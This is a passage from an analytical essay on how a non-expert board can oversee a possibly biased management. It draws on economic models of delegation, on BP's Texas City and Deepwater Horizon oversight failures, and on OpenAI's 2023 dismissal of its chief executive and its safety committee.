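
The board can also pay someone outside management to estimate the best day. If the estimate is right on average and its errors have variance v, a board that follows it has a loss of v. Following the estimate is better than delegating when v is less than b², meaning that the estimate's typical error is smaller than management's bias. If management's bias is ten days, an outside engineer who is typically off by eight days gives the board a smaller loss than delegation (0.0064 against 0.010), but one who is typically off by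 15 days gives it a larger loss.

An outsider with a bias of her own is less useful, because the square of the bias adds to the loss. If she also sells backup systems and recommends dates eight days too early on average, with the same typical error of eight days around that average, the loss is 0.0128, which is more than if the board had left the date to management. An independent source therefore needs to be accurate as well as free of management's control.

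A rough outside estimate is much more valuable when directors suspect that management's bias is large. If they were sure the bias was only five days, they would need an outsider with a typical error below five days. With a 30 per cent chance of a 40-day bias, an estimate beats plain delegation if its typical error is below about 22 days, and beats delegation with a latest date if its typical error is below about 17. The improvement must also justify the fee and the management time the outsider takes up.

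The board could also investigate its managers instead of the network. If it knew for certain which kind it had, it would delegate to the mildly biased kind and overrule the other, for an expected loss of about 0.027. That is only slightly below the 0.029 from setting a latest date, which costs the board almost nothing. An expensive inquiry into whether managers are trustworthy may therefore add little for a single decision, though its findings could also help with later ones.

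Management may respond to an outside estimate by saying less. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Moreno de Barreda showing that, in a model like this one, the expert's reports become less informative as the decision-maker's own information improves. Management may also learn less. Pei (2015) found in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* that experts who must spend effort or money to learn pass on everything they learn but study the problem in less detail. A vague report from the CISO may therefore mean that she did not study the problem closely.

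### Why a tougher board may hear less

So far, management's bias has limited what it tells the board, but the board's character can matter too. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, begin with directors' two roles, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. He gets better advice if he tells them what he knows. But better-informed directors are also more likely to interfere with his plans, and he dislikes losing control.

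In the 2005 version of their paper, the chief executive knows which set of projects is worth examining. If he tells the directors, they can find out which project in that set is best. If they gain control, they impose their choice; otherwise, they advise him on his. More independent boards try harder to gain control. He weighs the benefit of better advice against the greater chance of losing control, and shares what he knows only if the board's independence is below a certain threshold.

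With a bias of 0.1, good advice reduces his loss from 0.083 to 0.031. If he values being in control at 3.4 on the same scale, the threshold is at about half the maximum independence. The 3.4 is arbitrary, so the exact position of the threshold means little, but a board that becomes even slightly more independent than the threshold goes from hearing everything to hearing nothing.

Shareholders may therefore be better off with a friendlier board than they would otherwise choose. This is especially likely when the board is unlikely to learn the facts from anyone but the chief executive, as with a non-expert board overseeing a technical risk. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence improves oversight only if directors also get better access to information. A later model, described in *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), leads to the compatible prediction that boards will be less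 friendly when they can get information more easily.

Being friendlier won't necessarily get a doubtful board more information. The chief executive in this model shares information because he wants the directors' advice, and a non-expert board has little advice to offer about backup passwords. If its advice is worth nothing and he cares about control, he has no reason to talk even to a fairly friendly board. But directors may be able to offer money or protection from a superior who wants a cleaner report, and a CISO may value these more than advice.

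Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the board's advisory and monitoring roles, as in Germany, where companies have separate management and supervisory boards. A chief executive can then be open with his advisers. But if he values control enough, he won't volunteer anything to his monitors, who will have to rely on what they can learn themselves. A separate safety committee could challenge management without harming the board's other conversations with it, but would face the same difficulty, so it needs access to information as well as independence.

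In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), a chief executive's shareholding and his private benefits from control affect his openness in opposite ways. A board that wants him to be more open could therefore change how it pays him. If he expects to sell his shares before anything goes wrong, they give him less reason to be open about technical dangers.

### Catastrophes

Squared losses don't capture a danger that begins suddenly. Suppose attackers are certain to destroy the wholesaler's backups if the shutdown comes more than 25 days late. The directors still think there is a 30 per cent chance that management is badly biased. Badly biased management is always 40 days late if it has no limit, so delegating without one creates a 30 per cent chance of losing the backups.

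Overruling management and choosing day 50 is not much safer, because a quarter of the time the best day falls in the first 25 and day 50 is more than 25 days late. Ordering the shutdown for day 25 removes the danger, but the date will usually be too early, and the ordinary loss rises to about 0.146. This is still better than unlimited delegation if the loss from the disaster exceeds 0.32, roughly what the company would lose by missing the best day by 57 days.

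A possible catastrophe can therefore justify a strict limit even when the board knows much less than management. The directors need to know where the danger begins, which may take expert help, but they don't need to know the best day to shut down. A strict limit works only if erring in one direction is safe, and an early shutdown could also be catastrophic if it left hospitals without medicines. In a 2000 working paper with the same title as his article, Dessein noted that the benefits of delegation depend on how risk-averse the decision-maker is, so a board that especially fears large losses should not rely on the table's figures.

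### Repeated dealings and dismissal

Because directors and managers meet many times, the board can compare the dates management proposed for several shutdowns with the outcomes, which makes lying riskier for managers. This works for frequent decisions whose results soon become clear, but much less well for rare disasters.

Overruling management also does more harm when the same board and managers face repeated decisions. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) treats delegation within an organisation as a promise the boss can break, because the boss always keeps formal authority. A reputation for not interfering makes the promise believable. If the wholesaler's directors overrule management once to avoid a slight delay, they may hear vaguer reports on every later decision. They can reduce this risk by saying beforehand which decisions they will leave alone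 and what would make them step in.

The board can also replace the chief executive, and overruling him may amount to the same thing. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who argued in 2002 that a formal vote against a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him. But if the directors suspect only that three managers in ten are badly biased, a successor from the same pool is just as likely to be one of them. Replacement makes sense once they have evidence about this particular manager. If they know his bias is 40 days, delegating to a successor has an expected loss of 0.050, compared with 0.083 for overruling him without information. That difference has to outweigh the disruption and the loss of the departing chief executive's knowledge of the company.

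The threat of dismissal can also keep managers quiet. In an early draft of *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, the manager worries that what he reveals will change the board's opinion of his ability. A CISO who expects to lose her job over the 37 unexamined sites has a strong reason not to mention them.

### Facts that management can prove

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can say anything because nobody can check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second tradition in economics, in which experts can withhold facts but can't lie about them. If the CISO has a signed record of a successful restoration test at a site, she can show it to the board.

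When management could prove a fact but leaves it out, the board can learn from the omission. Suppose the directors know that every site has had such a test. The CISO will show them the good results, so they should assume that any site she leaves out did badly. She then has reason to show the mediocre results too, since the board would otherwise take them for failures. In the simplest case, this continues until she has disclosed everything except the very worst result, which the board can infer. Non-expert directors can use this reasoning because they only need to notice which of the 40 results are missing.

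Directors can't treat missing evidence as bad news if they don't know whether a test took place. The CISO may have nothing to show because nobody has examined the site, and directors with little time may not know which evidence should exist. Adams and Ferreira give a similar reason for assuming that boards can't simply punish a chief executive who reveals nothing. The board can address this by specifying the evidence in advance. If it requires a dated restoration test from each site by the end of the quarter, a missing result means that either the test failed or someone didn't follow the instruction, and the board should act in both cases.

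### Incompetence

The model assumes that the expert always knows θ, so it doesn't cover managers who misunderstand a danger. Suppose instead that management wants exactly what the board wants but misjudges the best day, with a typical error of ten days. Delegating gives the board a loss of 0.010, the same as with a ten-day bias. But the board now gains nothing by asking for a franker report, or by taking over the decision and relying on that report.

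A second opinion is more useful here than it would be if management were biased. An outside engineer with a typical error of 20 days is twice as inaccurate as management, so the board shouldn't follow her alone. But if their errors are independent, an average that gives management's estimate four times the weight of hers has a loss of 0.008, compared with 0.010 for management's estimate alone. Averaging helps because honest errors partly cancel out. The gain shrinks or disappears if the engineer works from management's register.

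Past decisions can help the board tell bias from incompetence. If management's dates have nearly always turned out too late, management is probably biased, and a limit on how late the date can be will help. If the dates have been too early about as often as too late, management is probably misjudging the problem, and the board should get a second estimate or find someone who understands the network better.

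## Sources of information that management does not control

A board that distrusts management needs independent channels, which bring it information that management has not chosen or edited. Few arrangements fully meet that definition. For example, the finance chief may set the internal auditors' budget, and an outside engineer may see only the documents that managers hand over. Before relying on a channel, directors can ask who appoints and pays the people in it, what raw data they see, and who can change their report. The usual answers are below, though companies vary.

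| Channel | Who appoints and pays | Raw data it sees | Who edits its report | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The audit committee approves the chief auditor; the company pays | Any company record the auditors know to ask for | The chief auditor, often after managers comment | Auditors confirm that a procedure exists without testing whether it works |
| Risk officer | The chief executive, often with the board's approval; the company pays | What business units report | The officer, sometimes with the chief executive | The officer is too junior to challenge profitable units |
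| Outside technical reviewer | The board or management, for one job | What the contract allows, plus the reviewer's own tests | The reviewer, after the company comments on facts | The client asks too narrow a question |
| Monitor inside the company | The board, or a regulator's settlement, for several years | Sites, staff and records within the remit | The monitor, or the committee that publishes the report | The danger lies outside the remit |
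| Confidential staff reporting | The company pays, often for an outside hotline | What staff see for themselves | Whoever sorts the reports | Staff are afraid to use it, or their managers do the sorting |

### What BP's directors heard before Texas City

The oil company BP tried nearly all of these channels within about ten years. On 23 March 2005 workers at its Texas City refinery were restarting a unit when a tower overfilled. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. No BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, as distinct from individual injuries such as slips and falls.

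BP's board had a committee that monitored safety, and management reported to it every year. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, read the reports for 1999 to 2005. Some contained clear warnings. The report for 2001 called a possible failure of process equipment "a high risk issue for the company". In the report for 2002, management promised that head office would track leaks and overdue inspections, but later reports to the committee gave neither figure. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks were increasing at BP's Toledo refinery and overdue inspections were increasing at its Whiting refinery. A director with no technical training could have noticed the missing figures by comparing the new report with the old one.

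In the report for 2003, the committee was instead told that major incidents involving equipment had fallen from 63 to 37 in a year. The panel thought citing this drop showed a lack of understanding, because such accidents are too infrequent for a one-year change to mean much. Management also kept presenting injury rates as a measure of overall safety. Even the report for 2005, the year of the explosion, described performance excluding Texas City as consistent with BP's "historical improvement trend".

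Each level of management combined the figures it received from the level below. By the time the figures reached the head of the refining and marketing division, nobody could tell from them how any single refinery was doing. The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame, and it didn't accuse anyone of hiding the data. It concluded that senior executives either never received the figures that pointed to trouble or didn't respond to them effectively.

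### Auditors and risk officers

BP's refineries also had safety audits, but the Baker Panel was concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work and BP's reliance on its own staff to do it. The auditors mainly checked that the systems required by law were in place. They reported some of the same faults repeatedly, especially overdue inspections and tests of equipment, but BP did not review the old audits for a pattern until 2006. Directors could have asked for a list of every repeated finding years earlier.

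Internal auditors can claim independence from management because they report to the board. In the widely used "three lines of defense" model, the people who run the business manage its risks, while specialists in risk and compliance help and challenge them. Both groups belong to management, and internal auditors check the work of both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries in which 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

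Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence exists about internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but an audit could make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Critics of the model also point out that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them, and that when several groups are checking, each may leave the hard work to another. At the hypothetical drug wholesaler, an auditor could confirm that every finding in the CISO's register has a rating and a repair date without learning that nobody has examined 37 of the 40 sites.

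The evidence on risk officers is better, though it comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at 74 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was well paid compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an outside director with banking experience.

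Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The banks chose their own risk officers, so this wasn't a randomised test. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless lending, which would make the officer partly a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this statistically, but no adjustment can fully rule it out. Their index also counts whether the risk committee includes a banker, so it can't show how much a non-expert board would gain from a strong risk officer alone. Still, the finding contrasts with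 the earlier one that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Perhaps an expert whose job is to limit risk behaves differently from one who is there to help the business grow.

### Two outside reviews of BP

In 2000 and again in 2003, BP hired the same outside firm to assess how well it complied with health, safety and environmental rules. In their first report, the consultants said that BP was better at planning than at measuring and reviewing the results. In their second, they said that management didn't understand the full extent of the gaps in compliance and hadn't asked for figures on it. The second report went to the chief executive's meeting in June 2003, less than two years before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

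Executives had requested that second review, set its question, and received its results. The question was whether BP complied with the law. The consultants appear to have answered it competently, but nobody had asked them to assess the likelihood of a refinery explosion. An honest outside reviewer can still leave a board uninformed if management decides what she examines.

In August 2005 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP's directors to commission what became the Baker Panel, an independent group with full access to company data, records and employee interviews. According to the agency, BP selected the 11 members and agreed to pay for everything, including any staff and experts the panel wanted to hire. The members included a union safety official, a retired admiral who had run the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and an MIT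 professor of system safety.

The panel collected much of its own evidence. It surveyed the workforce, interviewed hundreds of hourly workers, held public meetings near the refineries and hired technical consultants to assess all five American refineries. Steve Arendt led the consultants, so he had some interest in seeing the panel as influential. He later compared its effect, together with that of the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, to extending Sarbanes-Oxley to process safety, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*.

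BP could comment on the panel's draft to correct factual errors, but the panel controlled the final text. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries and said the board had not ensured that management ran an effective system. BP's funding didn't prevent these harsh conclusions, probably in part because a public agency had called for the review and people expected the report to be public. A consultant who reports privately and hopes for another contract has less protection from pressure to soften findings.

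The panel had less access to the top of the company. It never met BP's board, and relied on the yearly reports, extracts from committee minutes, a presentation by the company secretary and interviews with managers. It did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. But the Chemical Safety Board, which BP neither appointed nor paid, reported that executives had told Texas City to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25 per cent, despite three major accidents there in 2004.

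### The monitor at the refineries

The Baker Panel expected attention to its recommendations to fade over time, so it told BP's board to engage an independent monitor who would report annually on progress for at least five years. The board was to give the monitor technical support, set up a process to protect the monitor's independence, and publish the reports.

BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips who had sat on the panel, according to Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*. He started in May 2007 and reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, so his findings didn't have to pass through management. BP said the committee would produce the public report from his assessment, which gave directors some control over what outsiders read. Wilson knew the refineries and had spent his career in the industry.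 But he had helped write the recommendations, so he was not the ideal person to notice if one of them was mistaken or if they left something out.

His job was to measure BP's progress on the panel's ten recommendations. In his annual assessments, he credited the company with progress and listed work it still had to finish.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, provided a check separate from Wilson's. Under BP's September 2005 settlement with OSHA, an independent auditor studied the Texas City refinery and in June 2006 recommended that it adopt an industry standard for automatic safety systems, according to OSHA's *Timeline of Events Related to the BP Texas City Refinery Monitoring Inspection*. OSHA then inspected the refinery again and in 2009, more than two years into Wilson's term, issued 709 citations. Of these, 270 alleged that BP had failed to correct hazards covered by the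 settlement.

BP contested all 709 citations. It settled 270 of them in August 2010 and, by its own account, completed the agreed work in March 2012, with outside experts verifying it. Wilson could still have been right, because a company can make real progress on ten broad recommendations while hundreds of particular hazards remain. But a director who read only about the progress could have formed too favourable a picture. Unlike the monitor, the regulator could also penalise BP for leaving a fault uncorrected.

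### Why the monitor did not cover Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 people, injured 17 and caused serious environmental damage, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). An independent safety monitor had been in place at BP for almost three years, but his remit covered only the company's American refineries.

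The limit on the monitor's scope dated from 2005, when the Chemical Safety Board was investigating a refinery accident and so asked BP to review the oversight of its refineries. The panel's charter covered the five in the United States, the panel wrote its recommendations for those five, and the monitor tracked those recommendations. Each step followed reasonably from the one before, and drilling was left out without anyone having to conclude that it was safe.

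The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the organisational culture at Macondo had focused more on personal safety than on preventing major accidents. The panel had found a similar weakness at BP's refineries three years earlier. BP's directors knew from the panel's report that falling injury rates had given the refining business false confidence. Even without a monitor in the drilling business, they could have asked whether it was also judging its safety by injury rates.

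A wider remit might not have prevented the explosion. Someone who reports once a year on management systems would be unlikely to catch the decisions a crew made on one rig in its last days. At most, he could have warned the board that drilling had the same problem with its measures, and the board would still have had to act on the warning.

BP announced a central safety and operational risk unit in September 2010. BP told Congress that the unit's staff were independent of the business lines and separately checked decisions critical to safety. The unit covered drilling, but it was part of management, so it resembled the banks' risk officers more than it resembled Wilson. A later agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency gave BP an outside auditor and an ethics monitor. BP (2016), the company's annual report on that agreement, covered its American businesses and employees but excluded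 the parent company, BP p.l.c., where the main board sits, though there may be good legal reasons for that boundary.

BP's board did get better information. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked BP to appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety. BP instead added several directors with relevant backgrounds and hired an independent refinery expert to advise the safety committee. The agency accepted this in 2016 as a satisfactory alternative. BP also said that the committee now reviewed leaks and overdue inspections, the two measures that had disappeared after 2002. The agency described this as BP's assertion and judged it from information BP supplied.

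Directors can look for gaps of this kind without technical training. Once a year they can ask for a list of the hazards that could kill several people or ruin the company, and write beside each one the name of the person outside management who last examined it. At BP in 2009, the list would have included drilling, and the directors could have seen whether anyone outside management had examined it.

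### Reports from staff

Employees know things that no auditor has thought to ask about. Several workers at BP's refineries told the Baker Panel that they reported safety problems on paper to a supervisor, without knowing whether he entered them in the company's tracking system. The panel thought BP was probably underreporting accidents and near misses.

The panel also found that trust varied widely among the refineries. Cherry Point in Washington had a very open atmosphere, while BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. The same reporting system would probably have produced the least information at the refineries where the board most needed it. Directors can't tell from a low number of reports whether little is wrong or people are afraid to report. The panel recommended anonymous workforce surveys, which would help them find out. It also wanted BP to let staff report the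 great majority of unsafe acts, including their own, without fear of punishment.

Since 2002, American law has required the audit committees of listed companies to provide a confidential way for staff to raise concerns about accounting. Many companies use the same hotline for all other concerns. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider, and compared American public companies by how heavily their staff used the systems. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits and about 20 per cent less in settlements over three years.

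Nobody assigned the hotlines at random, so some or all of the difference could arise because managers who encourage staff to speak up also run their companies better in other ways. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of technical danger, since many hotline reports concern pay, harassment or a difficult manager. The study still gives directors a reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news or reward an executive for a fall.

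A hotline loses its independence if the person who sorts its reports sends them back to management. If the wholesaler's engineer reports the shared backup passwords and the hotline's operator forwards her message to the CISO's department, it goes to the same people who left the problem out before. The board can instruct the operator to send every report of a serious hazard to both the committee's chair and a technical reviewer who can explain it to the chair. In a small team, the engineer will be easy to identify from what she knows, even if her report is anonymous, so she also needs protection from her manager.

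### Letting interested parties correct each other

All these sources have interests, and a non-expert director can't judge the technical claims of any of them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when a listener can rely on such sources anyway. The listener in its model can be unsophisticated, believing whatever people prove to her and never wondering what they have left out.

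A decision-maker who lacks full information still reaches the right decision, meaning the one she would make if fully informed, when several conditions hold. The interested parties must know the relevant facts and be able to prove them. They may withhold facts but can't lie. And whenever she is about to make a different decision, at least one of them must prefer the right one. That party then has both a reason and the means to produce the missing facts.

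The choice of a date for the wholesaler's shutdown can satisfy these conditions. Suppose the head of sales always wants a later date and the head of infrastructure always wants an earlier one. If the directors lean towards a date that is too late, the head of infrastructure will show them how exposed the backups are. If they lean towards one that is too early, the head of sales will show them which pharmacies would miss deliveries. The directors don't have to know what evidence to ask for, whereas a board that hears only from management has to notice for itself what is missing.

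The argument fails when the parties want the same thing. If the CISO also wants a late date, because an early one would expose her neglect, a second or third manager who agrees with her adds no information. The argument also fails when nobody knows the fact, since no rival can prove what is wrong at 37 sites that nobody has examined.

Proof may be the hardest requirement to meet. The Post Office's branch managers had strong reasons to show that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. An organisation can also remove an inconvenient rival source of information, as the Post Office did in 2015 when it ended the contract of Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to examine Horizon.

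A board can create some opposition to management by hiring a reviewer whose reputation depends on finding faults. It can give her access to the same records as management and let each side see and answer the other's evidence. The reviewer may exaggerate, but the chief information security officer then has a reason to prove her wrong.

### How often to check

No board can check everything, but occasional checks can discourage concealment. Let q be the chance that someone checks a given site, d the chance that the check detects a hidden problem, L the penalty to the manager if it does, and g what he gains by hiding the problem. The manager can expect to lose more than he gains by hiding the problem if q × d × L is greater than g.

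If a check finds a hidden problem half the time (d = 0.5) and the penalty is ten times the gain, q must exceed 20 per cent, which means checking at least nine of the wholesaler's 40 sites. If the reviewer restores a site's data from its backups instead of reading the test record, d might rise to 0.9, and five sites would be enough. But if the penalty is only twice the gain and d is still 0.5, even checking every site won't make concealment unprofitable.

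Reducing what a manager gains by hiding a fault works as well as raising the penalty for hiding it. Much of that gain is escape from blame for the fault. If the board is more lenient about faults that managers disclose themselves, so that g falls by half while the penalty for concealment stays the same, the required q falls from 20 to 10 per cent. A board that punishes the fault and the concealment equally gives its managers a reason to hide faults, and perhaps a reason not to look for them.

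The chair should choose the sites at random shortly before the check, because managers who know which sites the reviewer will visit can prepare those and neglect the rest. The prospect of a check deters only managers who consider their chances of being caught. It won't deter one who sincerely believes the backups are fine, though the check may still find his mistake.

Deterring concealment takes less checking than finding faults. If five of the 40 sites have bad backups, a random sample of nine will include at least one of them about 74 per cent of the time. If the checks detect only half the problems, the chance of finding any of the five falls to about 46 per cent, so a clean sample is mildly reassuring at most. But if nobody has examined 37 of the 40 sites, a director who asks for the original reports on three sites chosen at random will miss the omission only by picking the three sites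 that have reports, a one in 9,880 chance.

### A routine for the wholesaler's board

NACD's *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (fifth edition, 2026) offers directors 15 tools, including a set of metrics, a sample report and advice on working with the CISO. One of its six principles concerns access to expertise, but none of the tools is mainly about independent checking, so a board that wants a routine for it has to design its own. The routine below uses the wholesaler as an example, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

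The directors set their thresholds in January, before anyone has seen the year's results. Within the past 12 months, every site must have restored its data from backup in less than two days. If more than two sites fail, an outside engineer will visit each of them, and the safety committee will meet again within a month. The two-day limit is mainly a business judgment about how long pharmacies can wait for medicines. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder for directors to decide that a disappointing figure is acceptable once they have seen it.

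Each quarter the committee's chair picks nine sites at random. The engineers responsible send their original reports to the committee and its outside reviewer at the same time as to their own managers. The directors won't understand everything in the nine two-page reports, but they can check the dates, what the engineers say they didn't examine, and whether the CISO's slides agree. The reviewer, whom the committee appointed and only the committee can dismiss, repeats the restoration at the same sites.

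The CISO's paper includes a page for written dissent. Anyone who worked on the paper and disagrees with it explains why in their own words, and the CISO may reply but may not edit what they wrote. If nobody dissents, she lists the people she asked. If a large department records no disagreements for a whole year, its staff are probably not speaking freely, and the reviewer should talk to its engineers.

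The committee then spends 20 minutes with the reviewer without managers in the room. The directors ask what she requested and didn't get, whether anyone tried to change her report, and what she would examine with another week. They also ask which serious hazards lie outside her remit, the question that would have mattered most at BP. They hold the session every quarter, even when there seems to be nothing to discuss, so no manager can read it as an accusation.

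Suppose that in the first quarter three of the nine sites have no record of a test. That exceeds the limit of two, so the engineer's visits go ahead without a debate about whether the CISO can be trusted. The CISO objects in writing that these sites hold only copies of data stored elsewhere. The directors can't judge this themselves, but they can ask the reviewer to restore one site's orders from the other copy. If that works, the CISO was right, and the board should exempt such sites when it sets next year's thresholds. If it fails, the board has found a serious fault and has reason to doubt the CISO's judgment, though it doesn't yet know whether she was dishonest.

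## OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has tried two of the remedies available to a board that distrusts management. In November 2023 its directors fired the chief executive because they no longer trusted what he told them. In 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee, which now includes two AI safety specialists and can stop the company from releasing a new model.

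### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business. On 17 November that board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that people still disagree about exactly what happened.

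The board had technical expertise in Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who removed Altman. The other three were outside directors who depended on management for most of what they knew about the company.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI director, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could hardly know how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

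Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that he told the board an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, then the company's newest model. Toner asked for the records and found that the panel had approved only one. She could discover this without understanding the additions, because she only had to compare Altman's statement with the records.

Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of her claims with the other people involved. The directors therefore had information that did not come through the chief executive, but part of it was another executive's unverified account.

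The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused it. When Toner's interview appeared, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, cited that finding and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

Toner's account and the review's finding are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests, because a director can stop believing what a chief executive says about safety checks without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. Under the review's finding, this would count as lost trust, and Toner could fairly call it a problem with overseeing safety. Neither shows whether Altman misled the board deliberately, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

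### Why dismissal brought no better information

Dismissing Altman could not show the directors whether the safety processes worked. If he had not returned, they would still have had to learn about those processes from the same staff and records. A new chief executive might have been more open, but would have needed time to find out what was true.

The directors also announced their conclusion without giving the evidence. Employees and investors had to choose between an unexplained accusation and a chief executive many of them knew and admired. They were in much the same position as a non-expert director hearing two conflicting accounts, and they judged by the reputations of the people involved. The directors may have had legal reasons to say little, but a few dated documents would have been harder to dismiss than the statement that the chief executive was "not consistently candid".

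An inquiry before the dismissal might have supplied such documents. Sutskever testified that he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, which helps explain why the directors did not begin with an inquiry. An inquiry needs access to records and staff that the chief executive controls, so announcing one can give him time to obstruct it. A board avoids this problem if it already has a reviewer working every quarter.

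A failed dismissal also weakens the threat of future ones. If a manager thinks a dismissal has only a 50% chance of lasting, the penalty he expects for hiding a problem is about half as large, and the board has to check about twice as often to deter him.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its leaders were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*. Because Altman was also chief executive, he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee was to spend its first 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the board.

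In August 2024 OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board and its safety committee (OpenAI, 2024). In 2023 his team developed automated ways to bypass the safeguards on language models, so he knows how they fail. He also advised Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security.

Altman left the committee later that year, and Kolter became its chair. By November 2025 it had four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US military's Cyber Command (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

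### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company and holds 26 per cent of its shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change, let it proceed in return for commitments.

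Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had opposed the restructuring, compares those commitments with what OpenAI has done since. Under the memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee belongs to the foundation and oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment". Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. O'Brien adds that Kolter has access to the information the company's board receives about AI safety decisions.

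The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. According to Stokel-Walker, it can do this even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Management writes those thresholds, so if the committee could only enforce them, it could not act if one was too lax.

The memorandum may have changed less than these provisions suggest. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the attorney general can now hold OpenAI to them. Leaders of the foundation and the company must meet regularly with the attorney general's office, which may hire experts at the foundation's expense.

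OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the resolution that defines its authority, according to Not For Private Gain. The company also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. That definition affects how much the committee can do. For example, choosing to run a test with fewer safeguards could count as a safety decision or as ordinary research management.

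### How independent the members are

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's board is allowed to consider only the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. But nobody can observe what a director is considering, and directors may not notice how their own interests affect their judgment.

Not For Private Gain lists ten foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board before the latest appointment. It found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer. Customers often benefit from getting a better model sooner, but their interests do not always match the company's, since an unsafe model could hurt them too.

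Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she thought directors who sit on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The foundation's directors therefore learn what their oversight involves partly from people they oversee, as boards do when their CISOs train them, though the training may still be good.

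### How OpenAI decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, and to speed up AI research. The concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

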